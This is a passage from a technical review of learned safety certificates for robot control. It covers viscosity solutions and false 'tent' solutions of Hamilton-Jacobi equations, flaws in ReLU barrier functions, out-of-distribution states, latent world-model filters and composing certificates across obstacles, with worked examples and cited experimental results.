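The same fold can occur in a safety problem, even with the cap $\hat V\le c$. Let the vehicle without brakes approach a long wall at 1 m/s from distance $d$. It can still shift sideways, but this does nothing to avoid the wall, so $V=d-\tau$. The function

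$$W=d-\min(\tau,|y|)$$

equals $d$ when no time remains, never exceeds $d$, and satisfies the variational inequality almost everywhere. At half a metre from the wall with one second remaining, the true value is −0.5 m. On the line $y=0$, however, $W$ is +0.5 m. The line could be anywhere along the wall, since nothing in the problem distinguishes one sideways position from another.

A smooth network has to round the ridge, so the violation can in principle be detected there. At the top of the rounded ridge, the slope in $x$ is zero while the value still grows by 1 m per additional second of horizon, so the residual is −1. But if the rounding is only about 1 mm wide, the average residual magnitude over a box reaching 1 m to each side is about 0.001. Halving the width halves this average but leaves the value error at the peak almost unchanged, so training can reduce the loss by sharpening a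 false ridge.

*Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) therefore measures the worst violation rather than the average. For a smooth network, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* proves that if the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon_2$ in size and the mismatch at zero remaining time never exceeds $\varepsilon_1$, the value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\tau$. The rounded tent comes close to this limit, with a worst residual of 1 and an error of almost 1 m after one second. CARe's training adds the largest loss in each batch to the average loss, with a weight of 10% at first and 30% later. The added term helps only if a sample in the batch falls on the rounded ridge.

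### How viscosity solutions exclude the tent

Mathematicians exclude false solutions with a rule for kinks. Crandall, Evans and Lions introduced functions that obey it as *viscosity solutions*. The rule tests a kink with smooth functions that touch $W$ there without crossing it. In the sign convention used here, it has two parts:

- If a smooth function touches $W$ from above, its residual $r$ at that point must be zero or positive.
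- If a smooth function touches $W$ from below where $W<c$, its residual must be zero or negative.

The solution must also never exceed $c$. At points where the function is smooth, the two parts together give the ordinary equation.

The tent fails the first part. The function $\varphi=\tau$ touches the tent's ridge from above, and its residual is $0-1=-1$. Physically, a point at $x=0$ cannot keep the value the tent assigns it. If the point stands still, that value falls by 1 m per second, and if it moves, the value falls faster.

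The valley in front of the post passes the test because no smooth function can touch it from above at the kink. A smooth function can touch it from below with any slope $p$ between −1 and 1, and the residual is then $|p|-1$, which is never positive.

The first part extends the subsolution condition to functions with kinks. A comparison principle shows that a function satisfying the first part can't lie above one satisfying the second if both have the correct values at zero remaining time. The value function is therefore the only function with those values that satisfies both parts.

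### Why false solutions lie above the true value

Jang and Xiao's Proposition 4, from November 2026, covers problems with control but no disturbance. It states that $W\ge V$ if $W$ has bounded slopes, equals $c$ when no time remains, and satisfies $\min\{r,\,c-W\}=0$ almost everywhere. Any such false solution is therefore too optimistic wherever it differs from $V$.

The proof uses an argument that Barron and Jensen published in 1990. Without a disturbance, the Hamiltonian is the maximum of functions that are linear in the slope, so it is convex:

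$$H\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i p_i\Big)\ \le\ \sum_i\lambda_i H(p_i),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A smooth function that touches a kink from below has a slope that is an average of nearby slopes of $W$. Where $W<c$, the residual is zero at those nearby points, so by convexity it can't be positive for their average. The second part of the viscosity rule therefore holds automatically, and the comparison principle gives $W\ge V$. Nothing enforces the first part.

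A disturbance removes the convexity. If only the disturbance acts, the example becomes $\partial W/\partial\tau=-|\partial W/\partial x|$, and the upside-down tent $\min(0,|x|-\tau)$ satisfies it almost everywhere but lies below the true value. In a game between control and disturbance, folds can occur in either direction. The proposition also applies to exact solutions, whereas a trained network's errors can have either sign.

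Jang and Xiao see their DeepReach tests as an example of the proposition. They trained a separate network for each of eight obstacle scenes and ran rollouts from states that the network accepted. After 2.4 minutes of training per scene, seven scenes had false-safe states, and the highest collision rate was 0.4%. After 10 and 48 minutes, no scene had false-safe states beyond the grid tolerance, but the highest collision rates were still 0.2% and 0.7%.

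These collisions are weak evidence for optimistic folds. If a large fold had caused them, false-safe states should have appeared in the comparison with the grid. Wrong steering near a kink, or errors smaller than the tolerance, would explain the results just as well. Rollouts using the grid solution also collided, at rates of up to 0.2%, which Jang and Xiao attribute to the grid spacing and time step at the boundary.

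A more informative test used their own architecture, which produced false-safe states and a collision rate of 0.14% when trained on the equation alone. They also trained 18 versions with a penalty on negative residuals, and 17 of these had no false-safe states or collisions in the same five settings. The penalty helps, but the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from kinks.

### Finding folds

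Random samples rarely land on a false ridge, but the filter's own policy drives the vehicle onto it. In the wall example, $W$ increases toward $y=0$, so the supposedly best evasive input shifts the vehicle toward that line and keeps it there. Jang and Xiao prove more generally that if a differentiable function respects the cap but exceeds the true value by $b$ at some state, the negative residuals along the trajectory its own policy produces from that state add up to at least $b$ in magnitude. In the example, $b$ is 1 m, and the rounded function has a residual of about −1 m/s along the ridge for one second. An auditor should therefore calculate residuals along rollouts as well as at random points.

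*Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test that needs no gradients. It studies a pursuit game with a known value function and a convex Hamiltonian. For such equations, the curvature of the true solution has a limit on one side, so only one type of kink can occur. In the tent's equation, valleys can occur but ridges can't. The test compares the network's output at nearby points. For the tent, the relevant quantity is

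$$\frac{W(x+s)+W(x-s)-2W(x)}{s^2}.$$

On a smooth part of the function, this quantity approaches a fixed number as the spacing $s$ shrinks. On the tent's ridge it equals $-2/s$, which is −20 for a spacing of 10 cm and −200 for 1 cm. The test detected the folded solutions in that game without using the exact values. In obstacle avoidance it could raise false alarms, because the true value function has a ridge between two walls. An auditor would have to check whether control can maintain the value on the ridge.

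Training can also use differences between nearby outputs instead of exact derivatives. For the tent's equation, one such scheme compares $W(x)$ with its two neighbours at distance $s$ and uses the steeper upward slope, or zero if both neighbours are lower. On the ridge both are lower, so the scheme uses a slope of zero and the residual is −1. With a spacing of 10 cm, the violation covers a band 20 cm wide, so random samples easily land in it.

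This scheme is *monotone*, meaning that raising a neighbour's value never lowers the calculated rate. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) relies on a classical theorem that solutions of stable, consistent and monotone schemes converge to the viscosity solution as the spacing shrinks. According to *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (2024), convergence also requires proper treatment of the boundary data and a comparison principle for the original equation.

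Monotone finite-difference schemes require extra computation and round the kinks somewhat. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, using two neighbours per variable adds 26 evaluations at each sample. Some schemes also add artificial diffusion, and too much of it raises real valleys in the value function unless the spacing between neighbours is small.

### Kinks that the network adds

Many networks use the *ReLU* activation, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The graph of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet where the input to some neuron is zero. The network usually has no derivative there, even if the true value function is smooth.

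Training software still returns a number for the derivative, usually by treating the derivative of a ReLU as a step from 0 to 1. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that this doesn't justify applying the usual barrier theorem, which requires a continuously differentiable function.

Zhang (2025), in *Resilient Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, gives an example where the mistake matters. The system is

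$$\dot x_1=x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+5x_2,$$

with no limit on $u$. The state must stay within 3 units of the origin, and the candidate certificate is

$$h(x)=1-|x_1|-|x_2|.$$

A ReLU network with four neurons can represent this function exactly. The function's claimed safe set is a diamond with corners one unit from the origin, well inside the permitted circle. Wherever $h$ is differentiable, $u$ affects its rate of change. Since $u$ is unbounded, some input always satisfies the barrier condition at these points, so checking only them reveals no violation.

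The certificate fails at the top corner, $(0,1)$. Keeping $h$ from falling requires $u\le-5x_2$, or about −5, on the edge just to the right of the corner, and $u\ge 5x_2-2x_1$, or about +5, on the edge just to the left. At the corner itself, $x_2$ rises at 5 units per second whatever the input is, so the state leaves the diamond. A state that starts at $(0.1,0.9)$ on the right edge moves up along it under the filter's command and reaches the corner in about 0.02 seconds.

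Zhang shows that every state in the diamond with $x_2$ above 0.2 eventually leaves it. Many of these states are also false-safe. Inside the permitted circle $x_1$ is at most 3, so once $x_2$ exceeds 0.6 it must keep rising until the state leaves the circle. Likewise, below −0.6 it must keep falling until the state leaves. The tips of the diamond beyond these two values make up 16% of its area, so at least 16% of the claimed safe set is false-safe.

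### The corrected condition for ReLU barriers

The correct condition comes from Nagumo's theorem, which says that the state can remain in a closed set only if, at every boundary point, some permitted velocity doesn't point out of the set. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) first worked this out for ReLU barriers. As Zhang presents it, at each boundary point there must be one adjacent flat piece and one permitted input such that

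1. the value of $h$ on that piece doesn't fall, and
2. the velocity doesn't carry the state out of that piece's region.

At the top corner of the diamond, the right-hand piece requires $u\le-5$ to keep $h$ from falling and $u\ge0$ to stay on the right. The left-hand piece requires $u\ge5$ to keep $h$ from falling and $u\le0$ to stay on the left. No $u$ meets both requirements for either piece, so the condition correctly rejects the certificate.

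At a simple valley, where $h$ is the maximum of two pieces, the condition requires an input that works for at least one piece. At a ridge, where $h$ is the minimum, the same input must work for both pieces, and this applies to the diamond's corner because it is on a ridge.

Some kinks on the boundary are harmless. In another of Zhang's networks, four pieces meet at one boundary point, but a large enough negative input keeps the value from falling on any of them.

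The filter must also change. Where several pieces meet, Zhang solves one quadratic program per piece, each with a constraint to stay in that piece's region, and uses the solution closest to the nominal command. Most states belong to only one piece, and there the program is the usual one.

Checking is simpler if the engineer fixes a continuous controller first. Ren and colleagues prove that it is then enough to check each relevant flat piece along its part of the boundary, including the edges, without examining every combination of pieces. The example passed the naive check only because that check allowed −5 on one side of the corner and +5 on the other, which a continuous controller can't do. *SEEV* (2024) searches for violations both on flat pieces and where they meet.

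### Handling genuine kinks

A smooth activation avoids the ReLU problem because the network has a derivative everywhere, so the ordinary barrier theorem applies. But it rounds off real valleys in the value function and sometimes adds ripples, as in the sine-activated network mentioned earlier. On the quadrotor gate problem, that network accepted about 2.1% of the box as safe. Its published error rates imply that about 94% of the rollouts from that set failed, though some of them may have started from safe states.

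Another option is to give the network several smooth outputs and use the largest. Two outputs, $y-0.05$ and $-y-0.05$, reproduce the valley in front of the post exactly. If each output is a subsolution, so is the maximum, because at a tie the controller can follow either one. The average may not be a subsolution. For these two outputs it is a constant −0.05, so steering in either direction doesn't increase it. Averaging several networks into an ensemble can cause the same problem.

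Jang and Xiao's network, which has four outputs, missed 0.89% of the true safe set, compared with 1.54% for a network with one output. But after training, the maximum of the four outputs covered only 0.03% more grid cells than the best single output, so most of the gain came from training with several outputs rather than from sharper valleys at run time. Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because one output that is too high makes the whole certificate too high.

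*ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) combines several finished certificates for the same controller by taking their maximum. If each claimed set keeps the state inside, so does their union. The union is at least as large as the largest single set and requires no further optimization.

A filter that only needs an evasive input can avoid gradients. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and colleagues simulate one short step with an input at its upper limit and another with the input at its lower limit, then compare the values of the two resulting states. They repeat this for each control input and each disturbance, so a system with two control inputs and one disturbance takes six evaluations.

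At the centre line in front of the post, both directions give the same value and either one works. Comparing values also helps with ripples. The gradient of the earlier rippled braking certificate can have the wrong sign at 4 m/s. Over a step of 0.05 s, full braking leads to 3.9 m/s and full acceleration to 4.1 m/s. The true values of these states differ by about 0.4 m, and the ripple can change that difference by at most 0.02 m, so the comparison chooses braking.

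Feng and colleagues use these comparisons to train a policy, which succeeded in 99.7% of rollouts on the narrow-passage problem, compared with 81% to 92% for versions trained by policy gradients. The method requires a model or simulator and assumes that the inputs enter the dynamics linearly. It also considers only extreme inputs, so it doesn't find the exact optimum for a system that updates in discrete steps. The comparison can't correct a value that is too high across the whole valley. For example, if the rounded certificate accepts a vehicle 2 cm from the centre line with 0.95 s left, no input can keep the vehicle safe.

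Engineers who need a quadratic program at a kink can use nonsmooth barrier theory, which replaces the gradient with the *Clarke generalized gradient*. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines this as all averages of the limits of nearby gradients. At the diamond's top corner, these are the vectors $(s,-1)$ with $s$ between −1 and 1. If one input must satisfy the barrier condition for all of them, the condition fails at $(0,-1)$, since $h$ then falls at 5 units per second whatever $u$ is.

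That requirement works for ridges but is too strict for valleys. At $y=0$ with 1.5 s left, the generalized gradient of the post's value function includes a zero slope in $y$, so the condition fails even though the vehicle can pass on either side. For a maximum, Samanipour and Poonawala require only that the condition hold for the most favourable slope.

A controller that handles a valley must also switch abruptly between left and right. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) uses an invariance theorem that permits such discontinuous controllers. On a real vehicle, noise near $y=0$ could make the filter alternate between the two directions until it is too late for either. The filter should therefore keep to the side it has chosen unless the other becomes clearly better.

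## States and scenes the training data did not cover

Suppose the training data for the braking vehicle end at 5 m/s and the vehicle is travelling at 7 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 12.25 m. A network that continues with the slope it learned at 5 m/s predicts $6.25+2.5\times 2=11.25$ m, so every position between 11.25 m and 12.25 m from the wall is false-safe at 7 m/s. A vehicle that starts braking at 11.25 m hits the wall at 2 m/s. The network may be perfect at every speed up to 5 m/s, and in that case test states drawn from the same data would show no error.

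### What demonstrations leave out

Recorded trajectories contain few states near or beyond the edge of the safe set, because competent drivers seldom approach it and almost never crash. If every recorded state is safe, a network that returns +1 (safe) everywhere fits the labels perfectly. Collecting unsafe labels by experience requires repeated failures. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, found that reinforcement-learning methods of the time, which learned safety by contrasting safe and unsafe trajectories, needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even for a simple pendulum. Their own method starts from a safe policy, collects data only inside the region it has certified so far, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict danger outside it. The method therefore needs an estimate of how wrong the model could be, and Luo and Ma call obtaining one an open question when conditions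 change.

A filter can also drive the system into states the training data did not cover, because its evasive input tends to steer toward states whose safety the network overestimates. If the vehicle could swerve onto a gravel shoulder that no demonstrator ever used, and the network happened to return +3 there, the filter would treat the shoulder as the best escape route.

Even a good filter changes which states the system visits, so data recorded without the filter no longer describe how the system operates. An engineer can run the filter, label the new states, retrain and repeat until the visited states stop changing. But Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that new trajectories can be expensive to collect and that a partly trained filter may produce unsafe ones.

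### How many samples a guarantee takes

Samples can prove something about the states between them if the function can't change too fast. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states. Suppose $L=2$ and a required quantity $q$, such as the slack in the barrier condition, is at least 0.1 at every sample. For any other state $x$ with nearest sample $x_i$,

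$$q(x)\ \ge\ q(x_i)-2\,\|x-x_i\|\ \ge\ 0.1-2\,\|x-x_i\|.$$

This guarantees $q(x)\ge 0$ only if $x$ is within 0.05 of the sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1, and covering a unit cube in $n$ dimensions takes $10^n$ samples. That is 1,000 samples in three dimensions and $10^{13}$ in thirteen, the number of dimensions in the quadrotor model. Halving the margin at the samples multiplies the number needed in thirteen dimensions by 8,192.

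Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used this argument to prove when a barrier learned from expert trajectories is valid. They assume known dynamics, draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every expert state, and require the union of these balls to stay clear of the failure set. Around the union they add a thin layer of artificial samples labelled unsafe. The learned function $h$ must then meet three conditions:

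- At the samples in the layer, $h\le-\gamma_u$, and the samples are less than $\gamma_u/L_h$ from any point of the layer.
- At expert states far enough from the layer, $h\ge\gamma_s$, with $\varepsilon\le\gamma_s/L_h$.
- At every expert state, the expert's own input satisfies the barrier condition with $\gamma_d$ to spare, and $\varepsilon\le\gamma_d/L_q$.

Here $L_h$ bounds how fast $h$ changes, and $L_q$ bounds how fast the slack in the barrier condition changes. Together the conditions keep the claimed safe set inside the region the data covers and make $h$ a valid barrier there.

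The conditions on the sign of $h$ are hard to satisfy together, because $h$ has to fall from $\gamma_s$ to $-\gamma_u$ over a short distance while changing slowly. Robey and colleagues therefore exempt expert states within $(\gamma_s+\gamma_u)/L_h$ of the layer from the positive bound, which may exclude a strip of familiar safe states from the certified set. The barrier condition is harder to certify, since $L_q$ depends on how fast the gradient of $h$ changes. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound that rate except by sampling after training. The condition also needs demonstrators who actively move away from danger, because a driver who merely coasts past it provides little margin.

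In the one example where Robey and colleagues checked every condition, the system had two state variables and the barrier was a weighted sum of 200 cosines. Every state was within about 0.017 of a sample, and the barrier condition held at the samples with a margin of 0.01. This guarantees the condition between samples only if its value changes by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. Covering a unit cube in six dimensions at that spacing would take about 730 million samples. For a six-variable aircraft problem, they trained a neural network instead, and their evidence for it is a set of simulated flights without collisions.

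The artificial layer marks the edge of the data, which may be far from the boundary of the safe set, so obtaining the proof this way produces false-unsafe states. Sensor error produces more of them. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to states estimated from measurements, where a faster-changing function needs a larger margin, denser data or smaller estimation errors.

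### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai give up the proof and train the network to be pessimistic away from its data. They start with a fixed set of safe and unsafe trajectories and the usual penalties for wrong signs and violated barrier conditions. For each safe state in the data they then sample several permitted inputs $v$, predict the resulting next states $x'_v$ with a learned model, and add the penalty

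$$\tau\,\ln\sum_v \exp\!\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big),$$

where $B$ is the barrier. For small $\tau$ this is close to the largest of the values $B(x'_v)$, so training pushes down whichever neighbouring state looks safest. If that neighbour resembles a recorded safe state, the other penalties push its value back up. If it is unfamiliar, nothing does. The sampled states are only one step away from the data, however, so the penalty builds a rim much like the artificial layer of Robey and colleagues. Beyond the rim the network still extrapolates.

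In a simple navigation task, an ordinary neural barrier already prevented every collision, and the extra penalty made almost no difference. The penalty mattered when the robot had to navigate from overhead images. The table averages the results for two controllers that imitate recorded trajectories, with 100 runs per row. The likelihood-based barrier, the earlier method, treats a state as unsafe if the expert would rarely take the action leading to it.

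| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 73% | 11% |
| Likelihood-based barrier | 97% | 12% |
| Conservative barrier | 90% | 0% |

A run can both collide and reach the goal. The conservative barrier lowered the success rate by five percentage points. It had no collisions in 100 runs, which supports an average collision rate below about 3%. With a hand-designed controller, the same barrier did worse, with 58% success and 4% collisions.

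Two simulated robots, one walking and one swimming, had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. A violation cost below 1 counted as safe. On the swimmer, the average cost over five controllers was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the ordinary barrier and 0.59 with the conservative one. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the ordinary filter did worse than no filter because it shifted the robot further from its training data, but they did not test this. With the conservative barrier, the average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30, though for one controller it dropped from 0.16 to 0.09. Another controller stayed above the cost limit on both robots despite the conservative barrier.

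### Certificates that work from images

A robot with only a camera has no ready-made list of positions and speeds to use as its state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a *latent state*, a list of numbers into which an encoder network compresses each image. A second network, the *world model*, predicts how the latent state changes with each action, and the certificate is trained entirely on these predictions. One of the paper's latent states has 544 numbers, so the covering argument would require $10^{544}$ samples. That is far too many to collect, although real images occupy only a small part of the space.

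The world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for an action that its training data did not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training images never show it entering one of two obstacles. When the model predicts the result of driving into that obstacle, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image. A certificate trained on such predictions learns to treat the obstacle as harmless.

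One remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and count a transition as a failure if their predictions disagree too much. The reachability computation then treats unfamiliar transitions as failures to avoid, along with the known ones. The check has to apply to the transition because the predicted latent state may look ordinary even when the transition is unfamiliar. In a test whose training data contained no failures, a certificate that checked only the familiarity of the latent state accepted 44% of the unsafe states. A certificate that used the disagreement measure accepted 5% of them and rejected 7% of the safe states.

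That result depends on the disagreement threshold. Seo and colleagues set it using held-out familiar data. This limits how often the check flags a familiar transition but does not bound how many dangerous transitions it misses. When they loosened the threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states accepted rose from 5% to 57%.

Another experiment used 1,000 simulations in which a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the disagreement measure, while unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. An uncertainty measure that also counted the task's natural randomness reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

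Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the car collided when it used the comparison filters. The paper's own filter measures the difference between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image, then takes the lowest certificate value within a radius based on recent errors. In this test, it steered the car away in time. But the method can react only after it observes an error. If the braking vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and loses half its braking power 4 m from the wall, it needs 8 m to stop, and the first evidence of the loss arrives with 4 m left.

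More data can't help if the encoder has discarded information the certificate depends on. A single photograph taken from a vehicle 5 m from a wall shows the distance but not the vehicle's speed. The vehicle needs 1 m to stop at 2 m/s and 6.25 m at 5 m/s, so the same image can come from a safe state or an unsafe one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent safety filters assume the latent state contains every variable the safety constraint depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that when this assumption fails, a filter calibrated to accept few failures must also reject safe states it can't distinguish from unsafe ones. Of the three designs compared in that paper, the one with a separate encoder for safety rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most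 goals.

### New obstacle layouts

A certificate for a moving robot usually also takes the obstacles as input, so the training scenes have to cover the possible layouts as well as the states. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) trained barriers for a seven-joint robot arm. Their planner succeeded in 75.6% of tests with one fixed obstacle and 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions, but only 33.0% when positions, heights and radii were random. The collision classifier that the barrier was meant to replace had reached 70.5% on random obstacles.

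Ravula and Ramesh suggest that 15,000 training scenarios were too few for the random obstacles. They also blame the training transitions, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles, whereas the deployed planner corrects its steps. The deployed planner often reached states with a negative barrier value, and from a value of −1 their condition requires only an improvement to −0.95. Their tests don't separate the two causes. Generating new transitions with the deployed planner would address the second cause.

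Much larger models also perform worse in new scenes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that receives the safety rule as a sentence. In a grasping task, the success rate fell from 74% to 60% on unseen scenes and rules, and the violation rate rose from 26% to 52%.

Jang and Xiao carried out the most detailed audit of certificates on new layouts, using a Dubins car and a one-second horizon. They defined twelve settings that vary the number, size and arrangement of the obstacles, including dead ends and areas 6.5 times as large as the training scenes. They tested up to eight scenes per setting. In each scene, they ran 2,000 rollouts from accepted states under the certificate's own policy and used grid solutions to find false-safe states.

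The network reads only nearby obstacles, since more distant ones can't affect the value over the one-second horizon. The car travels at most 0.6 units in that time, and the method caps the constraint function at 0.2, so an obstacle more than 0.8 units away never comes closer than the cap. This lets a network trained on small scenes work in large ones. The network accepts at most six circular obstacles. If more are within range, the method merges pairs into larger circles, and merging can only shrink the true safe set.

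They compared it with six other methods, retrained on the same kinds of obstacles. HJRNO, OCR, certFNO and ORN-CBF (from Derajić and colleagues) learn from grid solutions. PCR+ExactBC trains on the equation, with the obstacle positions and sizes as inputs. Template composition computes the value for each obstacle separately and takes the minimum. The table covers the nine settings that needed no merging. Recovery is the share of the true safe set that a certificate accepts, and the table gives each method's recovery in its worst setting. The last column gives recovery after a level shift large enough for rollouts to support a failure rate below 0.1%.

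| Method | Settings with false-safe states | Highest collision rate | Lowest recovery | Lowest recovery after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HJRNO | 9, in every scene | 14.6% | 98.0% | 19.4% |
| ORN-CBF | 9, in every scene | 2.7% | 98.8% | 49.6% |
| OCR | 9, in every scene | 1.1% | 99.2% | 78.9% |
| Template composition | 6 | 1.1% | 98.5% | 73.4% |
| PCR+ExactBC | 6 | 0.6% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| certFNO | 2 | 1.2% | 59.3% | 26.6% |
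| Jang and Xiao | 0 | 0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Before the shift, the three methods with false-safe states in every scene recover more of the safe set than Jang and Xiao's network does. But measuring recovery alone favors methods that label states safe too readily. When every method has to meet the same safety standard, Jang and Xiao's network recovers more than the other three.

"In every scene" can also overstate the problem. In a separate group of five settings, the highest false-safe rate was 2.2% for HJRNO and 0.06% for OCR. Jang and Xiao also ran the comparison themselves, using one training seed for each rival method and three for their own. Some rival methods needed converted inputs in some settings.

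The zero collision rate comes from 144,000 rollouts per seed but only 72 scenes. If those scenes were a random sample of the ones a robot will meet, collisions could still occur in about 4% of new scenes.

The method's failures occurred in the three crowded settings, where it had to merge obstacles. Recovery fell to between 86% and 94%, and one cluttered scene contained 784 false-safe grid points, about one in 100,000. All 784 points involved merged circles larger than any in training. A simple check on the input ranges flags these cases, but the robot then needs a fallback that works without the certificate. Two of the 48,000 rollouts with eight obstacles also ended in collisions. Both started from truly safe states, so the steering policy caused the collisions.

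### Searching for bad layouts during training

Jang and Xiao search for scenes that cause rare problems instead of relying on random scenes to reveal them. Their network reads at most six nearby obstacles, each described by two coordinates and a radius, so each input has at most 19 numbers, including the time remaining. Their *configuration mining* draws 4,096 random inputs at a time, adjusts them to make the equation residual as negative as possible, and feeds the 64 worst back into training. This is counterexample-guided training that searches over obstacle layouts as well as states.

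Mining reduced the share of inputs with a negative residual from 0.22% to 0.08%, measured on two million new inputs. Adding the same number of ordinary samples reduced it only to 0.16%, so most of the reduction came from the choice of samples.

Sampling the input space at a spacing of 0.1 in each of its 19 dimensions would take $10^{19}$ samples, and Jang and Xiao's main training run uses about 4.5 billion. These figures don't support their claim that training can sweep the input space exhaustively. Mining finds many of the worst cases, but it can miss one in a narrow region.

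They also applied the method to a quadrotor that has ten state variables and flies among spheres. No grid solution is possible for this system, so they used rollouts for the comparison.

| Setting | Collisions, PCR+ExactBC | Collisions, Jang and Xiao | Accepted after shift, PCR+ExactBC | Accepted after shift, Jang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few spheres | 0.11% | 0.010% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Many spheres | 0.49% | 0.13% | 60.9% | 50.2% |
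| Large room | 0.16% | 0.021% | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Their network collides less in every setting, but after the level shift it accepts more states than PCR+ExactBC only in the large room. Its advantage is therefore less consistent than on the Dubins car. With many spheres, merging put 59% of the inputs outside the training range in the scenes they examined. The result also depended on how strictly training penalized negative residuals, and a version trained with the looser setting from the Dubins car collided 2.5 to 15 times as often.

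### The minimum over obstacles can over-claim

Template composition has a flaw that better training can't remove. Let $c_k$ be the margin to obstacle $k$ and $V_k$ the exact value function for that obstacle alone. The margin to all the obstacles together is $c=\min_k c_k$, so $c\le c_k$ at every point of every trajectory. The best achievable worst margin for $c$ therefore can't exceed the one for $c_k$. Since this holds for each $k$,

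$$V\ \le\ \min_k V_k.$$

If each obstacle can be avoided on its own but no single manoeuvre avoids them all, the right side is zero or positive while $V$ is negative. The state is then false-safe even though every $V_k$ is exact.

Suppose the earlier vehicle without brakes, which can shift sideways at 1 m/s and must pass at least 1 m from a post's centre, approaches two posts side by side with centres 1.5 m apart. It is heading for the midpoint between them and will arrive in 0.5 s. For either post alone, the value is $0.75+0.5-1=+0.25$ m, because the vehicle can shift away from it. But shifting away from one post brings it closer to the other. Its best option is to drive straight on, 0.75 m from both centres, so the true value is −0.25 m.

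The minimum is exact if the same manoeuvre is best for every obstacle. Full braking, for example, is the best response to any number of walls straight ahead. A negative minimum is also reliable, because the vehicle can't avoid at least one of the obstacles. Jang and Xiao note that template composition was originally used this way, to certify unavoidable collisions. A composed function used in a safety filter needs its own check in scenes where obstacles interact. The same applies to the pairwise barriers that Derajić combines for a varying number of moving obstacles.

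### Averaging valid certificates

The average of several subsolutions may not be a subsolution, as the valley in front of the post showed. The general reason is that the Hamiltonian is convex when there is no disturbance. If the certificates $W_i$ for one scene have weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, the residual of their average satisfies

$$r_{\text{avg}}=H\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla W_i\Big)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\partial_\tau W_i\ \le\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,r_i.$$

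Each $r_i$ may therefore be non-negative while $r_{\text{avg}}$ is negative, which happens when the certificates rely on different manoeuvres.

The average still labels no unsafe state as safe, because every valid certificate is negative at unsafe states. But it no longer satisfies the barrier condition. With $t$ seconds left before the post, the average is $t-1$, which falls by 1 m per second whatever the vehicle does. A vehicle told to drive straight on can therefore hit the post even though it started from a state that the average correctly labelled safe.

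When networks make errors, averaging their outputs can create false-safe states. If one of three networks returns +3 at an unfamiliar unsafe state and the others return −1, the average is +0.33, so the state is accepted as safe. Taking the minimum would reject it. If all the certificates cover the same complete scene and at least one is valid, the minimum accepts no unsafe state. But the filter may still be unable to keep the vehicle inside the smaller set that the minimum accepts, because different certificates may require different inputs.

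### Obstacles that come into view

A certificate can be correct for the map it receives but wrong about the actual environment. Capping the certificate at the present margin, as Derajić does, excludes mapped obstacles from the claimed safe set, but not obstacles that the sensor hasn't detected yet.

Suppose the braking vehicle's sensor detects walls up to 5 m away, and the map treats everything beyond that as free. At 5 m/s on an apparently empty road, the certificate is positive. When the sensor detects a wall 5 m ahead, the value drops to $5-6.25=-1.25$ m, and even with immediate full braking the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. The barrier condition can't prevent this drop, because it limits only the changes that the vehicle's own motion causes.

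With a sensing range $R$ and a delay $\delta$ between detection and braking, the vehicle has to satisfy

$$\frac{v^2}{4}+v\,\delta\ \le\ R.$$

For a range of 5 m, the speed limit is 4.47 m/s without a delay and 4.09 m/s with a 0.2 s delay. A more accurate certificate would not raise these limits.

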